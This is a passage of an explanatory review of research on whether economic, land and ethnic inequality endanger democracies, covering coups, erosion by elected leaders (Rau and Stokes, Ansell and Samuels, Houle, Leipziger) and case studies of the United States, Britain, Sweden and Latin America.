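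In 2008, Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors argued that the link between income and democracy was spurious, because longer-lasting differences between countries had made some of them both rich and democratic. The link with inequality is open to similar doubt. A colonial history of large estates and forced labour, for example, could leave a country with both concentrated wealth and weak courts.

### Land inequality and income inequality

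Ansell and Samuels (2015), in *Inequality and Democratic Survival*, a preliminary conference paper, suggest that average income may partly reflect the weakness of landowners. They extend their theory of wealthy outgroups from the creation of democracy to its survival. Landowners who once controlled a dictatorship have good reason to want it back, because democracy taxes them and lets their workers leave. A rich urban class wants protection from the old rulers but may dislike the taxes that a mass electorate chooses. Greater wealth makes this class a more tempting target, but also gives it more influence over what an elected government spends. They therefore expected land inequality to endanger democracies and income inequality to have no clear effect.

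Their results mostly agree with this. For 1820 to 1992, they found that a democracy with median rural inequality had a yearly chance of survival about one percentage point lower than one with very low rural inequality (the 5th percentile of democracies). Moving from the median to the 95th percentile reduced it by about three more points, though this estimate was much less certain. For 1955 to 2004, the corresponding reductions were 3.7 and about eight points. A separate test of how long democracies lasted also linked rural inequality to breakdown. But the evidence on rural inequality was inconclusive when they tried to distinguish democracies that had become permanently safe from those that had merely survived so far.

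Income inequality had no statistically significant effect in either period, though this does not mean that the effect was zero. For 1820 to 1992, the best estimate is that a rise of 0.10 in the Gini coefficient lowers a democracy's yearly chance of survival by about 0.2 percentage points, but the usual margin of error runs from a reduction of 1.7 points to an increase of 1.3. Since the yearly risk of breakdown was only 1% or 2% in many countries, a 1.7-point reduction in the chance of survival could more than double that risk.

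Ansell and Samuels also divided democracies by average income and by whether rural inequality was above or below the median. The table shows the share of each group that broke down each year, with the number of country-years in brackets.

| Income per head | Low rural inequality | High rural inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Below $1,000 | 0% (19) | 8% (123) |
| $1,000–2,000 | 3% (38) | 5% (331) |
| $2,000–3,000 | 0% (51) | 3% (405) |
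| $3,000–4,000 | 3% (67) | 1% (382) |
| $4,000–5,000 | 3% (117) | 1% (235) |
| $5,000–6,000 | 0% (143) | 3% (108) |
| $6,000–7,000 | 0% (124) | 5% (20) |
| $7,000–8,000 | 0% (97) | 0% (23) |
| $8,000–9,000 | 0% (91) | 4% (24) |
| Above $9,000 | 0% (694) | 0% (72) |

Ansell and Samuels conclude that democracies with low rural inequality are safe above $5,000, but that those with high rural inequality are safe only above $9,000. The higher threshold depends on very few events, since the 4% breakdown rate is one breakdown in 24 country-years. The contrast across all incomes above $5,000 is more impressive, with about five breakdowns in 247 country-years of high rural inequality and none in 1,149 of low rural inequality. But between $3,000 and $5,000 the pattern reverses, and they do not explain why.

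Ansell and Samuels found an effect of land inequality but not of income inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, while Haggard and Kaufman found an effect of income inequality but not of land inequality. Both pairs measured land inequality from the share of land in family farms, but Ansell and Samuels adjusted it for urbanisation. They also used different income data and covered different years. Nobody has settled which of these choices produced the disagreement.

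### Whether democracy redistributes

The rich have less reason to fear democracy if it barely changes the distribution of income. Acemoglu and colleagues tested this with yearly data on 184 countries from 1960 to 2010, comparing countries that became democratic with those that did not. They found that democracy eventually increased tax revenue as a share of national income by about 16%, for example from 20% to about 23%. They found no reliable effect on inequality, although some measures showed a decline.

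There are several possible reasons why higher taxes might not make incomes more equal. When the rich lose legal control of government, they may spend more on lobbying or on influencing parties and local police. Constitutions, the threat of a coup, or the threat of capital leaving the country may limit what voters can do. Middle-class voters may also use their influence to direct public spending to themselves rather than to the poor.

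Democracy can increase inequality by opening opportunities. Apartheid kept black South Africans out of many skilled jobs. When these barriers fell, some moved into well-paid work while others remained poor, so inequality among black South Africans could grow even as discrimination declined. Dictators sometimes redistribute for their own reasons. The Shah of Iran began a land reform in 1963 that helped free him from dependence on the landed elite, and Peru's military government broke up estates in the early 1970s.

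The theory that the rich overthrow democracies to avoid redistribution could be true even if democracies have redistributed little. Voters who fear a coup may choose low taxes, and democracies that would have redistributed heavily may have fallen before they could. The lack of redistribution is a bigger problem for the claim that the rich normally lose a great deal when a country democratizes. If they often lose little, they often have little to gain from a coup, unless they misjudge what voters will do.

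Dorsch and Maarek found that democratization had opposite effects on inequality in equal and unequal dictatorships, a difference that an average also hides. They studied 154 countries and 66 changes between democracy and dictatorship from 1961 to 2010. In the long run, democratization raised the Gini (on a scale of 100) by nearly 4 points where it had been about 27, and lowered it by nearly 7 points where it had been about 59. They described this as a move towards a "middle ground", and estimated that the effect changes from an increase to a decrease at a Gini of about 39. Leipziger (2023) makes a related argument about inequality between ethnic groups in *Does Democracy Reduce Ethnic Inequality?*

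The changes were mainly in what people earned before taxes and transfers. Dorsch and Maarek conclude that democracy redistributed market opportunities more than it redistributed income directly. When fairly equal dictatorships democratized, they tended to liberalize their markets, which allowed earnings to become more unequal. Very unequal dictatorships that democratized invested more in public services and in the state's capacity to provide them.

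Measurement error could produce a similar pattern. If a survey overstates inequality in one year, the next will probably give a lower figure even if nothing has changed, so extreme readings tend to be followed by ones closer to the average. In Dorsch and Maarek's data, the Gini in Malawi and in Sierra Leone fell by about 18 points, a very large change, in the decade or so after democratization. Dorsch and Maarek ran placebo tests for this kind of drift and concluded that it alone did not explain their results.

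To show that democracy caused the change in inequality, they used the share of other countries in the region that were democratic, counting only those that had started the period under the same type of regime. Democracy often spreads in regional waves, so this share helps predict whether a country will democratize. It isolates the effect of democracy only if events in neighbouring countries do not affect inequality at home in other ways. A wave of democracy that arrived together with freer trade could violate this condition.

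In a May 2026 preprint, *Does Democratization Reduce Inequality?*, Sharif and Schwarz re-analysed the data and concluded that the method fails this condition. They add that Dorsch and Maarek tried to use one source of outside variation to estimate both the effect of democracy and how that effect changes with initial inequality. A single linear relationship cannot separate the two. To separate them, Sharif and Schwarz modelled the relationship between the regional share and democracy as a curve, which provides additional variation. They found no statistically significant effect of democracy on the Gini, whether or not they took initial inequality into account.

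Their re-analysis removes much of the support for the middle-ground theory as a causal claim. It has not yet received as much scrutiny as the original article, and there could still be a moderate effect even though the result is not statistically significant. But the theory that democracy is dangerous to the rich now lacks good evidence that democracy usually makes incomes more equal.

### Why the results conflict

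Some of the disagreement is to be expected because democracies rarely break down. Suppose high inequality doubled the yearly risk of breakdown from 1% to 2%, and researchers had 1,000 country-years of data on equal democracies and 1,000 on unequal ones. They would expect 10 breakdowns in the first group and 20 in the second. But chance can easily add or remove several in each group, and a standard statistical test would miss the difference about half the time. Real studies must also account for income, growth, previous coups and many other factors, with no more breakdowns to learn from.

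Researchers disagree about which events count as transitions. Only 36 of the 65 transitions on Haggard and Kaufman's first list also appear as transitions in Polity. Croatia, for example, counts as a democracy from 1991 on that list but only from 2000 in Polity.

Figures on inequality are worse. Boix's test of income inequality between 1950 and 1990 had only 587 observations, spread very unevenly across countries. Democracies fail most often in poor and unstable countries, which also conduct the fewest household surveys. Dropping these countries removes many of the breakdowns from the sample, but if a researcher estimates the missing values instead, the result depends partly on the method used.

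Different measures can also put the same country at opposite ends of the scale. When Thailand's democracy fell in 1991, the country was in the most unequal third of developing countries by capital's share of manufacturing income, in the middle third by the Gini and in the most equal third by land distribution. The coup could therefore count as evidence for or against the redistribution theory, depending on the measure, although the case history suggests that inequality had little to do with the coup.

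Democracy may also affect inequality. The economist Dani Rodrik found that democracies pay higher wages and give workers a larger share of national income. Long-lived democracies might therefore have low capital shares because they have lasted, which would make Houle's measure look like a better predictor of survival than it is. Inequality may also rise shortly before a breakdown because an economic crisis is destroying jobs and weakening the government. Houle's later study found that future democratization did not predict current inequality, which helps to answer the objection for transitions to democracy but not for breakdowns.

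Very unequal democracies have been rare, especially those with large estates. Ansell and Samuels had few cases with high rural inequality, so they could estimate its effect fairly precisely only at low levels. The few very unequal democracies that exist may also be unusual, because an elite with much to lose is more likely to allow elections if it has already secured protection for its property. The survival of such a democracy would not show what happens when the rich have no protection.

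## Evidence on elected leaders who weaken democracy from within

Coups have become less common since the Cold War, and elected presidents and prime ministers now threaten democracy more often than coups do. In *Alarm or Caution?*, Somer and McCoy (2026) call gradual erosion under elected governments the primary challenge to liberal democracy in this century.

A coup needs officers with troops and, in the models of redistribution, rich people who want to escape taxation, whereas a leader who erodes democracy needs votes, usually at more than one election. Many of those votes may come from people who feel the economy has left them behind and resent the rich. Inequality could therefore endanger a democracy even if its richest citizens were content with it.

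*Trash-Talking Democracy*, a book draft by Stokes (2024), describes the methods these leaders share. They harass journalists, fill the high courts with allies, defy the legislature and take control of independent public bodies. In El Salvador in May 2021, President Nayib Bukele's party used its new legislative majority to dismiss Supreme Court judges and the attorney general. The court soon approved Bukele's attempt to relax presidential term limits. Elections usually continue, but the leader may make it harder for opponents to vote, or may reject the result after losing.

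### How Rau and Stokes identified erosion

Most leaders overstep their powers at some point, so researchers need a rule that separates erosion from ordinary misconduct. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) adopted one from the political scientist Melis Laebens. She distinguishes vertical accountability, the ability of voters to judge and remove a government, from horizontal accountability, the ability of courts, legislatures and similar bodies to restrain it.

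Laebens used the answers of V-Dem's country experts to twelve questions. Seven concern vertical accountability, such as whether the government harasses journalists and whether election officials are independent, and five concern horizontal accountability, such as whether the government obeys the high court. She counted a country as eroding if at least one score of each kind fell significantly within five years and the country was not already authoritarian when its leader first won office. Her statistical threshold was lenient (68% confidence, where researchers more often use 95%), but she also examined each case and removed those in which the decline did not come from a leader's grab for power.

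This method identified 23 spells of erosion in 22 countries, lasting nine years on average. The Philippines had two spells, and the other countries include Brazil, Hungary, India, Poland, South Africa, Turkey, the United States and Venezuela. Rau and Stokes's main analysis covers 92 countries from 1995 to 2020 and includes 1,922 country-years, about 9% of which were years of erosion.

### How the risk rises with inequality

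The simplest of Rau and Stokes's models predicts erosion from the Gini coefficient alone, measured after taxes and transfers on a scale of 100:

log odds of erosion = 0.067 × Gini − 4.934.

A Gini coefficient ten points higher roughly doubles the odds that a country's democracy is eroding, where the odds are the chance that it is eroding divided by the chance that it is not. South Africa is the most unequal democracy in the data, so the equation has not been tested at higher levels of inequality.

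The model estimates the chance that a country's democracy is eroding in a given year, whether the erosion began that year or earlier. Democracy in a country that always had the US Gini coefficient would be eroding in about two of every 25 years. Stokes's draft treats the US figure as roughly a one-in-eleven chance that a leader who erodes democracy would win the presidency, which overstates the risk of erosion beginning.

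Just the Social Facts' *Economics and/or politics?* (2025), a blog post that re-analyses the data, counts only the year each spell started. A ten-point rise in the Gini again roughly doubles the odds, but from a much lower base. The last row of the table applies the post's equation to the same three countries.

| | Sweden | United States | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 26.4 | 38.4 | about 62 |
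| Chance of being in erosion in a given year | 4% | 8.4% | 31% |
| Chance of erosion starting in a given year | 0.4% | 1.1% | about 6% |

Using the Gini alone, one can tell a randomly chosen eroding country-year from a randomly chosen non-eroding one about two thirds of the time, compared with half the time by guessing. Adding the year raises this to 78%, and adding national income raises it to 80%.

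Erosion became much more common during the period. With inequality and income held constant, its odds rose by about a fifth each year. Rau and Stokes think leaders learned from one another. Hugo Chávez, for example, had Venezuela's constitution rewritten in 1999 and gained enormous powers, and the presidents of Ecuador and Bolivia later did much the same. But any worldwide change that built up over these years, such as the spread of social media, could produce the same trend.

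### Top shares, national income and age

Rau and Stokes found the same pattern when they replaced the Gini with the shares of income and of wealth that went to the top 1%, the top 10% and the bottom half. Larger top shares and smaller bottom-half shares were both associated with more erosion. Eleven of the twelve tests were statistically significant, and the twelfth narrowly missed. The wealth share of the top 1% predicted erosion best, by a small margin.

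Rau and Stokes used country fixed effects, which compare each country only with itself in other years, to rule out explanations based on lasting differences between countries, such as their colonial histories. Higher inequality still predicted erosion. This is better evidence than a comparison between Sweden and South Africa, but it comes from few countries. Only countries that eroded in some years and not in others affect the estimate, which excludes the 70 or so that never eroded.

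National income strongly predicts whether a democracy will survive coups, but it had a weak and inconsistent effect on the risk that elected leaders would weaken democracy from within. For a country in the middle on both measures, moving up to the 75th percentile of inequality raised that risk more than twice as much as moving down to the 25th percentile of income. In Stokes's draft, inequality also raised the risk more in rich countries than in poor ones. She suggests that poorer people in rich countries may find the gap more visible and more irritating.

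Rau and Stokes found no evidence that older democracies were better protected against elected leaders who weaken them, even after excluding the United States, the oldest democracy in their data. Long-established democracies had seldom suffered coups, perhaps because their officers had learned to stay out of politics, but that restraint does little to stop an elected president from replacing judges.

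### Polarization and distrust

In *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, an article for the American Federation of Teachers, Rau and Stokes describe two ways inequality could lead voters to support elected leaders who weaken democracy. One is affective polarization, in which people come to detest the supporters of other parties, which can happen even if the parties' policies are not far apart. Other researchers have found more polarization in unequal countries and American states. Leaders can make it worse by blaming the rich, immigrants or a minority for their supporters' troubles.

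Polarized voters may tolerate attacks on democracy without wanting to end it. Suppose a voter rates the harm from a leader's attack on the courts at 10. If she rates the harm she expects from the rival party at 4, she will vote for the rival. If she comes to rate that harm at 15, she will keep supporting the leader, even though she values the courts as much as before.

The second route is what Rau and Stokes call "institutional nihilism", the belief that a country's current institutions cannot solve its most important problems. People who see great wealth alongside their own struggles may decide that the economic rules are unfair, and then see little reason to respect the political ones. Andrés Manuel López Obrador, Mexico's president from 2018 to 2024, called the federal courts "rotten" and complained about the high salaries of election officials. Voters who believe this see little to lose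 from an attack on the courts. Such distrust could spread even where parties are weak and few people identify with one.

To test the first route, Rau and Stokes added V-Dem's measure of polarization to their model. Polarization strongly predicted erosion, and inequality remained a significant predictor. With polarization and the year as predictors, the model ranked an eroding country-year above a non-eroding one 83% of the time, and adding the Gini raised this to 88%. The Gini should have added nothing if inequality led to erosion only by polarizing people and V-Dem's experts had measured polarization perfectly.

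The experts' measure of polarization is imperfect, however, so some of the effect attributed to inequality may be due to polarization. The opposite error is also possible, because leaders often polarize voters on purpose, so polarization may be partly a result of erosion. The test therefore cannot show how much of inequality's effect passes through polarization.

Rau and Stokes also did not include a measure of distrust in these models, so the evidence for the second route comes from elsewhere. In an experiment in Mexico, Stokes and two colleagues showed people López Obrador's claims that the election authority was corrupt, then showed some of them a rebuttal. The rebuttal improved people's opinion of the authority, even among supporters of the president's party. This suggests that what leaders say can affect trust in institutions, but not that inequality made people distrustful.

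### The United States, Britain and Sweden

Stokes traces the argument in most detail for the United States. Her book *The Backsliders* (2025) also emphasises grievance, distrust of elite institutions and polarization, according to the UChicago News article *New book highlights economic inequality at the heart of democratic backsliding*.

From the 1980s, the United States lost many well-paid factory jobs for people without degrees, unions declined and income inequality rose. The Democratic Party, which had drawn much of its support from industrial workers, increasingly courted educated professionals. President Bill Clinton championed a free-trade agreement with Mexico and Canada that unions distrusted, and in 1996 he signed a law tightening welfare conditions. Republicans still opposed social spending. Many working-class voters now had no major party that clearly represented their economic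 interests.

Donald Trump appealed to these voters in 2016 by attacking trade agreements and immigration, and he later rebuked Republicans who wanted to cut popular social programmes. His record was more conventional, as he cut taxes in 2017 and repeatedly tried to repeal the law that had extended health insurance. Stokes argues that this combination solved an old problem for parties close to business, which need poorer people's votes but do not want to alienate rich donors. The rich can therefore benefit from a leader who erodes democracy even if they did not intend to weaken it.

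In 2016, Trump won 62% of white voters who had no degree and an income below the median, and in 2020 he won 59%. But the typical Trump voter was an affluent Republican, so economic hardship explains only part of Trump's support.

During Donald Trump's first term, members of his administration defied congressional subpoenas more than 100 times. After he lost the 2020 election, he called it fraudulent and pressed state officials to overturn the result. The courts rejected his claims and the armed forces refused to help him, but his party offered little resistance.

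Britain came close to democratic erosion but did not meet Laebens's criteria. Inequality there rose steeply from the 1970s and was approaching the American level by the end of the century. In September 2019, Prime Minister Boris Johnson suspended Parliament for five weeks while it was debating how to leave the European Union. The Supreme Court ruled the suspension unlawful, and Parliament reopened and blocked his plan to leave without an agreement. His government later restricted protests and required voters to show photo identification. In 2022, his own party forced him out after a series of scandals.

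Parties in a parliamentary system can remove a prime minister more easily than American parties can remove a president, but Stokes thinks the leaders' popularity mattered more. Johnson had lost the support of many Conservative voters, so his colleagues had an electoral reason to replace him, while most Republican voters remained loyal to Trump.

Sweden was more equal and less polarized than either country. Its main anti-immigration party, the Sweden Democrats, came second in the 2022 election and gained considerable influence over policy. But its leader did not become prime minister or even demand the post, and as of early 2024 Stokes saw no threat to the courts, the press or elections.

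The three countries fall in the order that Stokes's argument predicts, with the most erosion in the most unequal and polarized of them. But they also differ in their electoral systems, welfare states and history, and three cases are too few to separate these possible causes. The timing is also hard to explain, because nationalist parties grew in much of Europe between 2008 and 2018, when inequality was falling by one measure in many rich democracies. Stokes cites a study of 15 such countries by Noam Lupu and Jonas Pontusson, in which the income share of the richest tenth fell in ten of them during those years. Voters may have been reacting to the earlier rise in inequality, or to their own stagnant wages rather than to the incomes of the rich.

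### Leaders who attack the rich

In Latin America, most leaders who eroded democracy came from the left and blamed a wealthy elite. Stokes attributes this partly to the region's party systems, where parties' economic and social positions are more closely linked than in Europe. Using expert surveys of party positions, she found a correlation between the two of 0.71 in twelve Latin American countries and 0.38 in Europe. A European party can combine nationalism with generous pensions, while Latin American politics more often divides into a left that favours redistribution and a right that opposes it.

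In Venezuela, two established parties had together won more than 70% of the vote in most elections since 1947. In 1989, the more left-wing of them began a programme of austerity and market reforms, and lost much of its support. In 1998, Chávez won the presidency after promising to replace a corrupt political order, and the candidate both parties backed got 34%. By 2024 Venezuela was an autocracy, and Chávez's successor stayed in power after an election he had probably lost by a wide margin.

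These cases resemble the outcome Aristotle feared, in which conflict between rich and poor ends in tyranny. They also complicate the claim that inequality and democratic erosion reinforce each other. According to Rau and Stokes, incomes became more equal under Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador, both of whom eroded democracy. Poorer citizens may therefore gain income while losing some of their power to remove the government. If such leaders reduce inequality, the measured link between inequality and erosion would understate how much inequality contributes to erosion.

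Inequality does not always predict whether a democracy will erode. Hungary, Poland, Serbia and Ukraine had fairly equal incomes, but democracy eroded in all four. Colombia was very unequal, but opponents in the legislature prevented President Álvaro Uribe from eroding its democracy. Stokes compares inequality to smoking, which makes lung cancer more likely but does not cause it in every smoker.

### From erosion to breakdown

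Democratic erosion often stops before democracy ends. Voters in Poland removed the governing party in 2023 after eight years of attacks on the courts and public media, and South Africa's ruling party forced President Jacob Zuma to resign in 2018. *Why Democracies Survive*, an article using evidence from 1920 to 2019, reports that democracies have survived such episodes more often than they have broken down. It attributes this largely to economic development and competition between parties.

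In *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), Daniel Treisman is more sceptical that anything new is happening. He found that the share of countries that were democratic was at or near its highest ever, and that the economic characteristics of existing democracies explained the current rate of decline well. AFT reports that a later version of his work put the chance of American democracy falling to Hungary's level at less than one in 3,000. That estimate is compatible with an 8.4% chance that the United States was in erosion, because a country can lose much accountability without falling that far.

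*Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2026) argues that older theories of democratic stability would have warned of the danger in Western countries, especially the United States. This makes Treisman's low estimate look more like a product of the limits of recent statistical models, which were fitted mainly to data on coups and poorer countries. But the claim is easier to make in hindsight, and few people predicted the danger.

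### Objections to the statistical evidence

In a letter to the journal that published Rau and Stokes's study, K. Fiscella found it striking that only three variables predicted erosion. In *Reply to Fiscella* (Rau and Stokes, 2025), they explained that they had also tested corruption, but neither it nor their closely related measure of how well the bureaucracy works had a consistent effect. They defended their choice of period by saying that erosion was less common and the data were worse before the 1990s. They accepted that inequality was only one factor in the wave of erosion.

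The blog post Just the Social Facts identifies a more specific omission, which is whether a country has a presidential or parliamentary system. Outsiders can win a presidency without first building a party in parliament, and legislatures find presidents hard to remove. Erosion began in 14 of 488 country-years under presidential systems (2.9%), but in only 4 of 1,115 under parliamentary ones (0.4%). The estimated effect of inequality stayed the same when the post adjusted for whether a country had a parliamentary system, so this difference does not explain the effect, even though many of the most unequal democracies have presidents. The post is informal and has not been peer reviewed.

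The measure of erosion relies on expert opinion, which the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have criticised as a guide to democratic trends. If experts everywhere had become gloomier, measured erosion would mainly rise over time, and unequal countries would not look worse than equal ones. The bias would be more serious if experts judged leaders more harshly in unequal countries. Rau and Stokes point out that the questions experts answer are specific, and that Haggard and Kaufman identified nearly the same cases in a 2021 book. When Rau and Stokes recoded the three countries on which the lists disagreed (India, the Philippines and Senegal), their result held.

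The choice of countries is harder to defend, because Rau and Stokes excluded democracies that fell to coups. Those democracies are mostly poor and young, and some might have eroded under an elected leader if soldiers had not acted first. Excluding them may therefore understate how much wealth and age protect democracies. It could also raise or lower the estimate for inequality, depending on how unequal the excluded democracies were.

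### Wealth inequality in American states

The 50 American states share a constitution, so comparing them avoids some of the difficulties of comparing countries. In a working paper, Schechtl (2025) combined new estimates of wealth inequality in each state with an index of how democratic its institutions are. States with more unequal wealth tended to have lower democracy scores. States where wealth became more concentrated also tended to become less democratic, even after he adjusted for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes. The association was strongest for the shares of wealth held by the richest 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

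Some states do not fit the pattern. In an interview with the Stone Center (2025), Schechtl noted that New York has some of the most unequal wealth in the country but a fairly good democracy score. He thinks wealth gives people more political influence than income does because they can accumulate it, pass it on and spend it on campaigns, media or think tanks. If he is right, inequality could erode democracy through the direct actions of the rich as well as through resentful voters.

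His results do not show which route was at work. He also found that growing Republican strength in a legislature was associated with democratic decline where wealth inequality was rising. Jacob Grumbach, who created the index, had earlier identified Republican control of state government as the main cause of decline. The party could have changed voting rules and district boundaries as part of a national strategy, in states where fortunes happened to be growing. The wealth figures are also uncertain, because researchers had to estimate them by combining census data with a national survey of household finances.

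### Why a broader measure shows no effect

Ansell and Samuels (2018), in *Why Inequality Does Not Undermine Democracy*, reached the opposite conclusion from Rau and Stokes. They used data on more than 100 countries since 1960 to test whether a country's democracy score fell after inequality rose. They used three sources of democracy scores and separate measures of income, land and wealth inequality. In every test, they compared each country only with itself and looked for an effect five years later.

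Ansell and Samuels found no consistent effect of inequality on democracy, before or after 1990. They estimated that a ten-point rise in the income Gini lowered a country's score on V-Dem's scale from 0 to 1 by about 0.01, with a margin of error of roughly 0.02. In richer countries, however, higher income inequality preceded slightly lower scores on the Polity index. This fits Stokes's finding that inequality is more dangerous in rich countries, but Ansell and Samuels ran so many tests that a few significant results could have arisen by chance.

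Their explanation is that rich people usually have little reason to undermine democracy, because elites often helped to design its institutions and because, as in Ansell and Samuels's theory of how democracies begin, democracy protects their property better than a dictator would. If this is right, it counts against the idea that the rich attack democracy to avoid redistribution. It has less bearing on leaders who win office with the votes of discontented citizens, because they do not need the rich to want democracy weakened.

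The statistical results may also conflict less than they seem to. In Rau and Stokes's equation, the chance that a country's democracy is eroding rises from about 7% to 12% when the Gini rises from 34 to 44. If erosion lowers a country's V-Dem score by 0.2, which is a large fall, the average score would drop by only about 0.01, because most countries would not be eroding at either level of inequality. That drop is as large as Ansell and Samuels's best estimate and well within their margin of error. A test of average scores could easily miss an effect concentrated in a few countries.

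Comparing each country only with itself over time makes small effects even harder to detect, because a country's Gini usually changes slowly. Rau and Stokes found an effect with this kind of comparison, so method cannot explain the whole disagreement. They also used later data and a measure that ignores small changes in democratic quality.

Ansell and Samuels suggest that inequality between cultural groups may matter more than inequality between individuals. Rich and poor members of an ethnic or religious group can unite against another group, while people with similar incomes may feel they have nothing in common.

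## Inequality between ethnic and religious groups

Ansell and Samuels's suggestion about cultural groups owes much to research on civil war. Frances Stewart, a development economist at Oxford, called inequality between such groups "horizontal" and inequality between individuals "vertical". Horizontal inequality, in her sense, includes unequal access to political office and unequal recognition of languages and customs, as well as gaps in income, land and schooling. She expected conflict to be most likely where a group was both poor and powerless, because its leaders and its ordinary members would then both have reason to fight.

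### Three countries with the same Gini

Imagine three countries with eight people each. In every country four people earn 20 and four earn 60, so the Gini coefficient is 0.25. Each country also has two ethnic groups of four.

| | Poor members of A and B | Average income in A | Average income in B | Gini within A | Gini within B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 2 and 2 | 40 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
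| Partly divided | 3 and 1 | 30 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Fully divided | 4 and 0 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Real countries are less extreme, but the two kinds of inequality are only weakly correlated. Leipziger (2023), in *Democracy and Ethnic Inequality*, found an average correlation of 0.3 between the Gini for household income and his three main measures of inequality between ethnic groups.

A proposal to tax the rich would split both groups in the mixed country, but in the fully divided one it would set one group against the other, and a person's name, accent or religion would usually show which side they were on.

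Members of a poorer group can also explain their position in a way that poor individuals often cannot. As Leipziger points out, many ethnic gaps go back to conquest, slavery or legal discrimination, so a leader can plausibly blame them on political decisions rather than on talent or effort. People who share this grievance may already share a language, places of worship and newspapers, which makes them easier to organise than people who have only poverty in common.

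People put up with inequality more readily if they expect to gain from it later. In 1973 the economist Albert Hirschman compared them to drivers stuck in a two-lane tunnel. When the other lane starts to move, the drivers still stuck feel better at first, because they think their own turn will come soon. They have less reason to think so if everyone in the moving lane belongs to a different ethnic group, because people can seldom join a richer ethnic group, even though they may become rich themselves.

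### Equality within each group

Political scientists have long argued that divisions are less dangerous when they cut across each other. The American sociologist Edward Ross wrote in 1920 that a society with many such divisions is "sewn together by its inner conflict". *Ethnic Inequality and the Dismantling of Democracy* (Houle, 2015) builds on this idea and predicts that inequality between ethnic groups endangers democracy mainly where incomes within each group are fairly equal.

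Part of his argument is that coup leaders usually come from a group's elite and, once in power, need the support of its other members, so they have to offer policies those members want. In the fully divided country, the mean income is 40 and everyone in the richer group earns 60. Under the tax model used earlier, they all want a tax of zero, so coup leaders could give their followers the policy they want themselves. If instead one member of the richer group earned 150 and the other three earned 30, the group's average would still be 60, but the three poorer members would want a tax of 25%. That tax would cost the richest member about 29, so a coup would be worth less to that person.

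The other part concerns loyalty. People identify more strongly with their ethnic group if its members live much as they do and outsiders live differently. If incomes vary widely within both groups, many people will have more in common economically with someone in the other group. Houle adds that strong loyalties can turn elections into a count of each group's members. If one group has 60% of the voters and everyone votes for their own group, the other 40% will lose every election, whatever the government's record, and have little reason to accept the result.

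He also thinks a coup is easier to organize along ethnic lines than along class lines. Coup leaders can reach supporters through existing ethnic networks, and those supporters are less likely to switch sides because people cannot change their ethnicity as easily as their class.

Some researchers on civil war argue the reverse, that inequality within a group makes conflict more likely because its rich members can pay its poor ones to fight. Houle replies that this reasoning does not apply to coups, which cost little to stage and cause most democratic breakdowns.

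### Breakdowns in 71 democracies

Houle tested his prediction with data on 241 ethnic groups in 71 democracies between 1960 and 2007. Few countries publish income figures by ethnicity, so he used surveys that record a person's ethnic group and some sign of how well off they are. In many poorer countries, interviewers asked whether people had a refrigerator, a television, a radio, a bicycle, a car and electricity. Counting these gives a score from 0 to 6. Elsewhere he used questions about income. Nineteen countries had both types of survey, and Houle used them to estimate and adjust for the difference between their results.

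To measure inequality between groups, he divided each group's average by the national average, took the logarithm and squared it. In the fully divided country, the poorer group scores 0.48 and the richer one 0.16. A group with twice the national average scores the same as one with half of it, so the score shows how far a group is from the average but not in which direction. He measured inequality within a group by the Gini coefficient among its members.

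He then estimated each group's chance of starting a democratic breakdown in a given year:

| Inequality within the group | At the mean between-group score | One standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| Low (10th percentile) | 0.044% | 0.66% |
| High (90th percentile) | 0.106% | 0.027% |

Between-group inequality made a breakdown about fifteen times more likely in the top row and less likely in the bottom row. The increase in risk was statistically significant only where the Gini within the group was below about 0.37. When Houle ignored inequality within groups, he found no effect of between-group inequality. He found the same pattern when he compared whole countries instead of groups.

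The fifteenfold increase applies to a very large gap. Taken at face value, the higher score means a group is more than twelve times as rich as the national average, or less than a twelfth as rich, while the median group is about twice or half as rich. The effect remained when Houle dropped the most extreme groups. But the data contain only 39 breakdowns, which is a small number for estimating how one kind of inequality changes the effect of another.

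The dates of the surveys are a bigger concern. Most took place after 1980, and Houle applied their results to earlier years because he reasoned that inequality changes slowly. In Nigeria, for example, Igbo officers led the coup of January 1966, and Houle notes that the Igbo have one of the lowest levels of internal inequality among the African groups in his data. But the surveys came more than twenty years after the coup. By then, the Igbo-led region of Biafra had fought and lost a war of independence, and the government had given many bank customers there a flat £20, however much they had held. The low inequality among the Igbo could therefore be partly a result of the conflict that followed the coup. Houle's results held when he used only the years after 1980, which makes it less likely that such cases explain them.

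Richer groups were more likely than poorer ones to start a breakdown, and groups with a share of government were more likely to do so than excluded ones. In the analysis of excluded groups alone, no poor group started one, though their poverty may still have had an effect. In Guatemala, conflict between the government and the Maya population helped bring about the 1982 coup, but soldiers carried it out. Houle also cites research linking ethnic inequality to the rise of the Shining Path, the guerrilla movement that President Alberto Fujimori gave as a reason for closing Peru's congress in 1992. Poor indigenous Peruvians were among the many who supported Fujimori.

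Some very unequal countries avoided breakdown. South Africa ranks near the top of Houle's list and has remained democratic since 1994. Canada is the most ethnically unequal Western democracy in his data. In Quebec, English speakers earned on average 49% more than French speakers in 1961, and French speakers were fairly equal among themselves. The gap helped create a nationalist movement, and in 1970 its violent fringe kidnapped two officials and killed one. The federal government sent in troops and suspended civil liberties, but democracy survived.

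### Six measures that disagree

Leipziger compared Houle's measure with five others. Some researchers use household surveys, some combine satellite images of night lights with maps of where ethnic groups live, and V-Dem asks experts how far access to schools, clean water and health care depends on a person's social group. All six are meant to measure much the same thing, but only two of the 14 possible comparisons gave a correlation above 0.4, whereas rival measures of democracy usually correlate at 0.8 or more. Houle's measure was slightly negatively correlated with the one based on night lights.

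Leipziger then repeated four published studies, including Houle's, with different measures. The results generally depended on which measure he used. Houle's own data are therefore not enough to support his condition about equality within groups.

In his own analysis, Leipziger relied mainly on V-Dem's measure and compared each country with itself over time. He found no link between ethnic inequality and the chance that a dictatorship would become democratic. In dictatorships, greater ethnic inequality went with both more protest and more repression, and he thinks these cancel each other out. In democracies, a typical rise in ethnic inequality (one standard deviation within a country) nearly doubled the yearly risk of breakdown. Neither income inequality between households nor a V-Dem measure of unequal access between economic classes had a significant effect in the same test.

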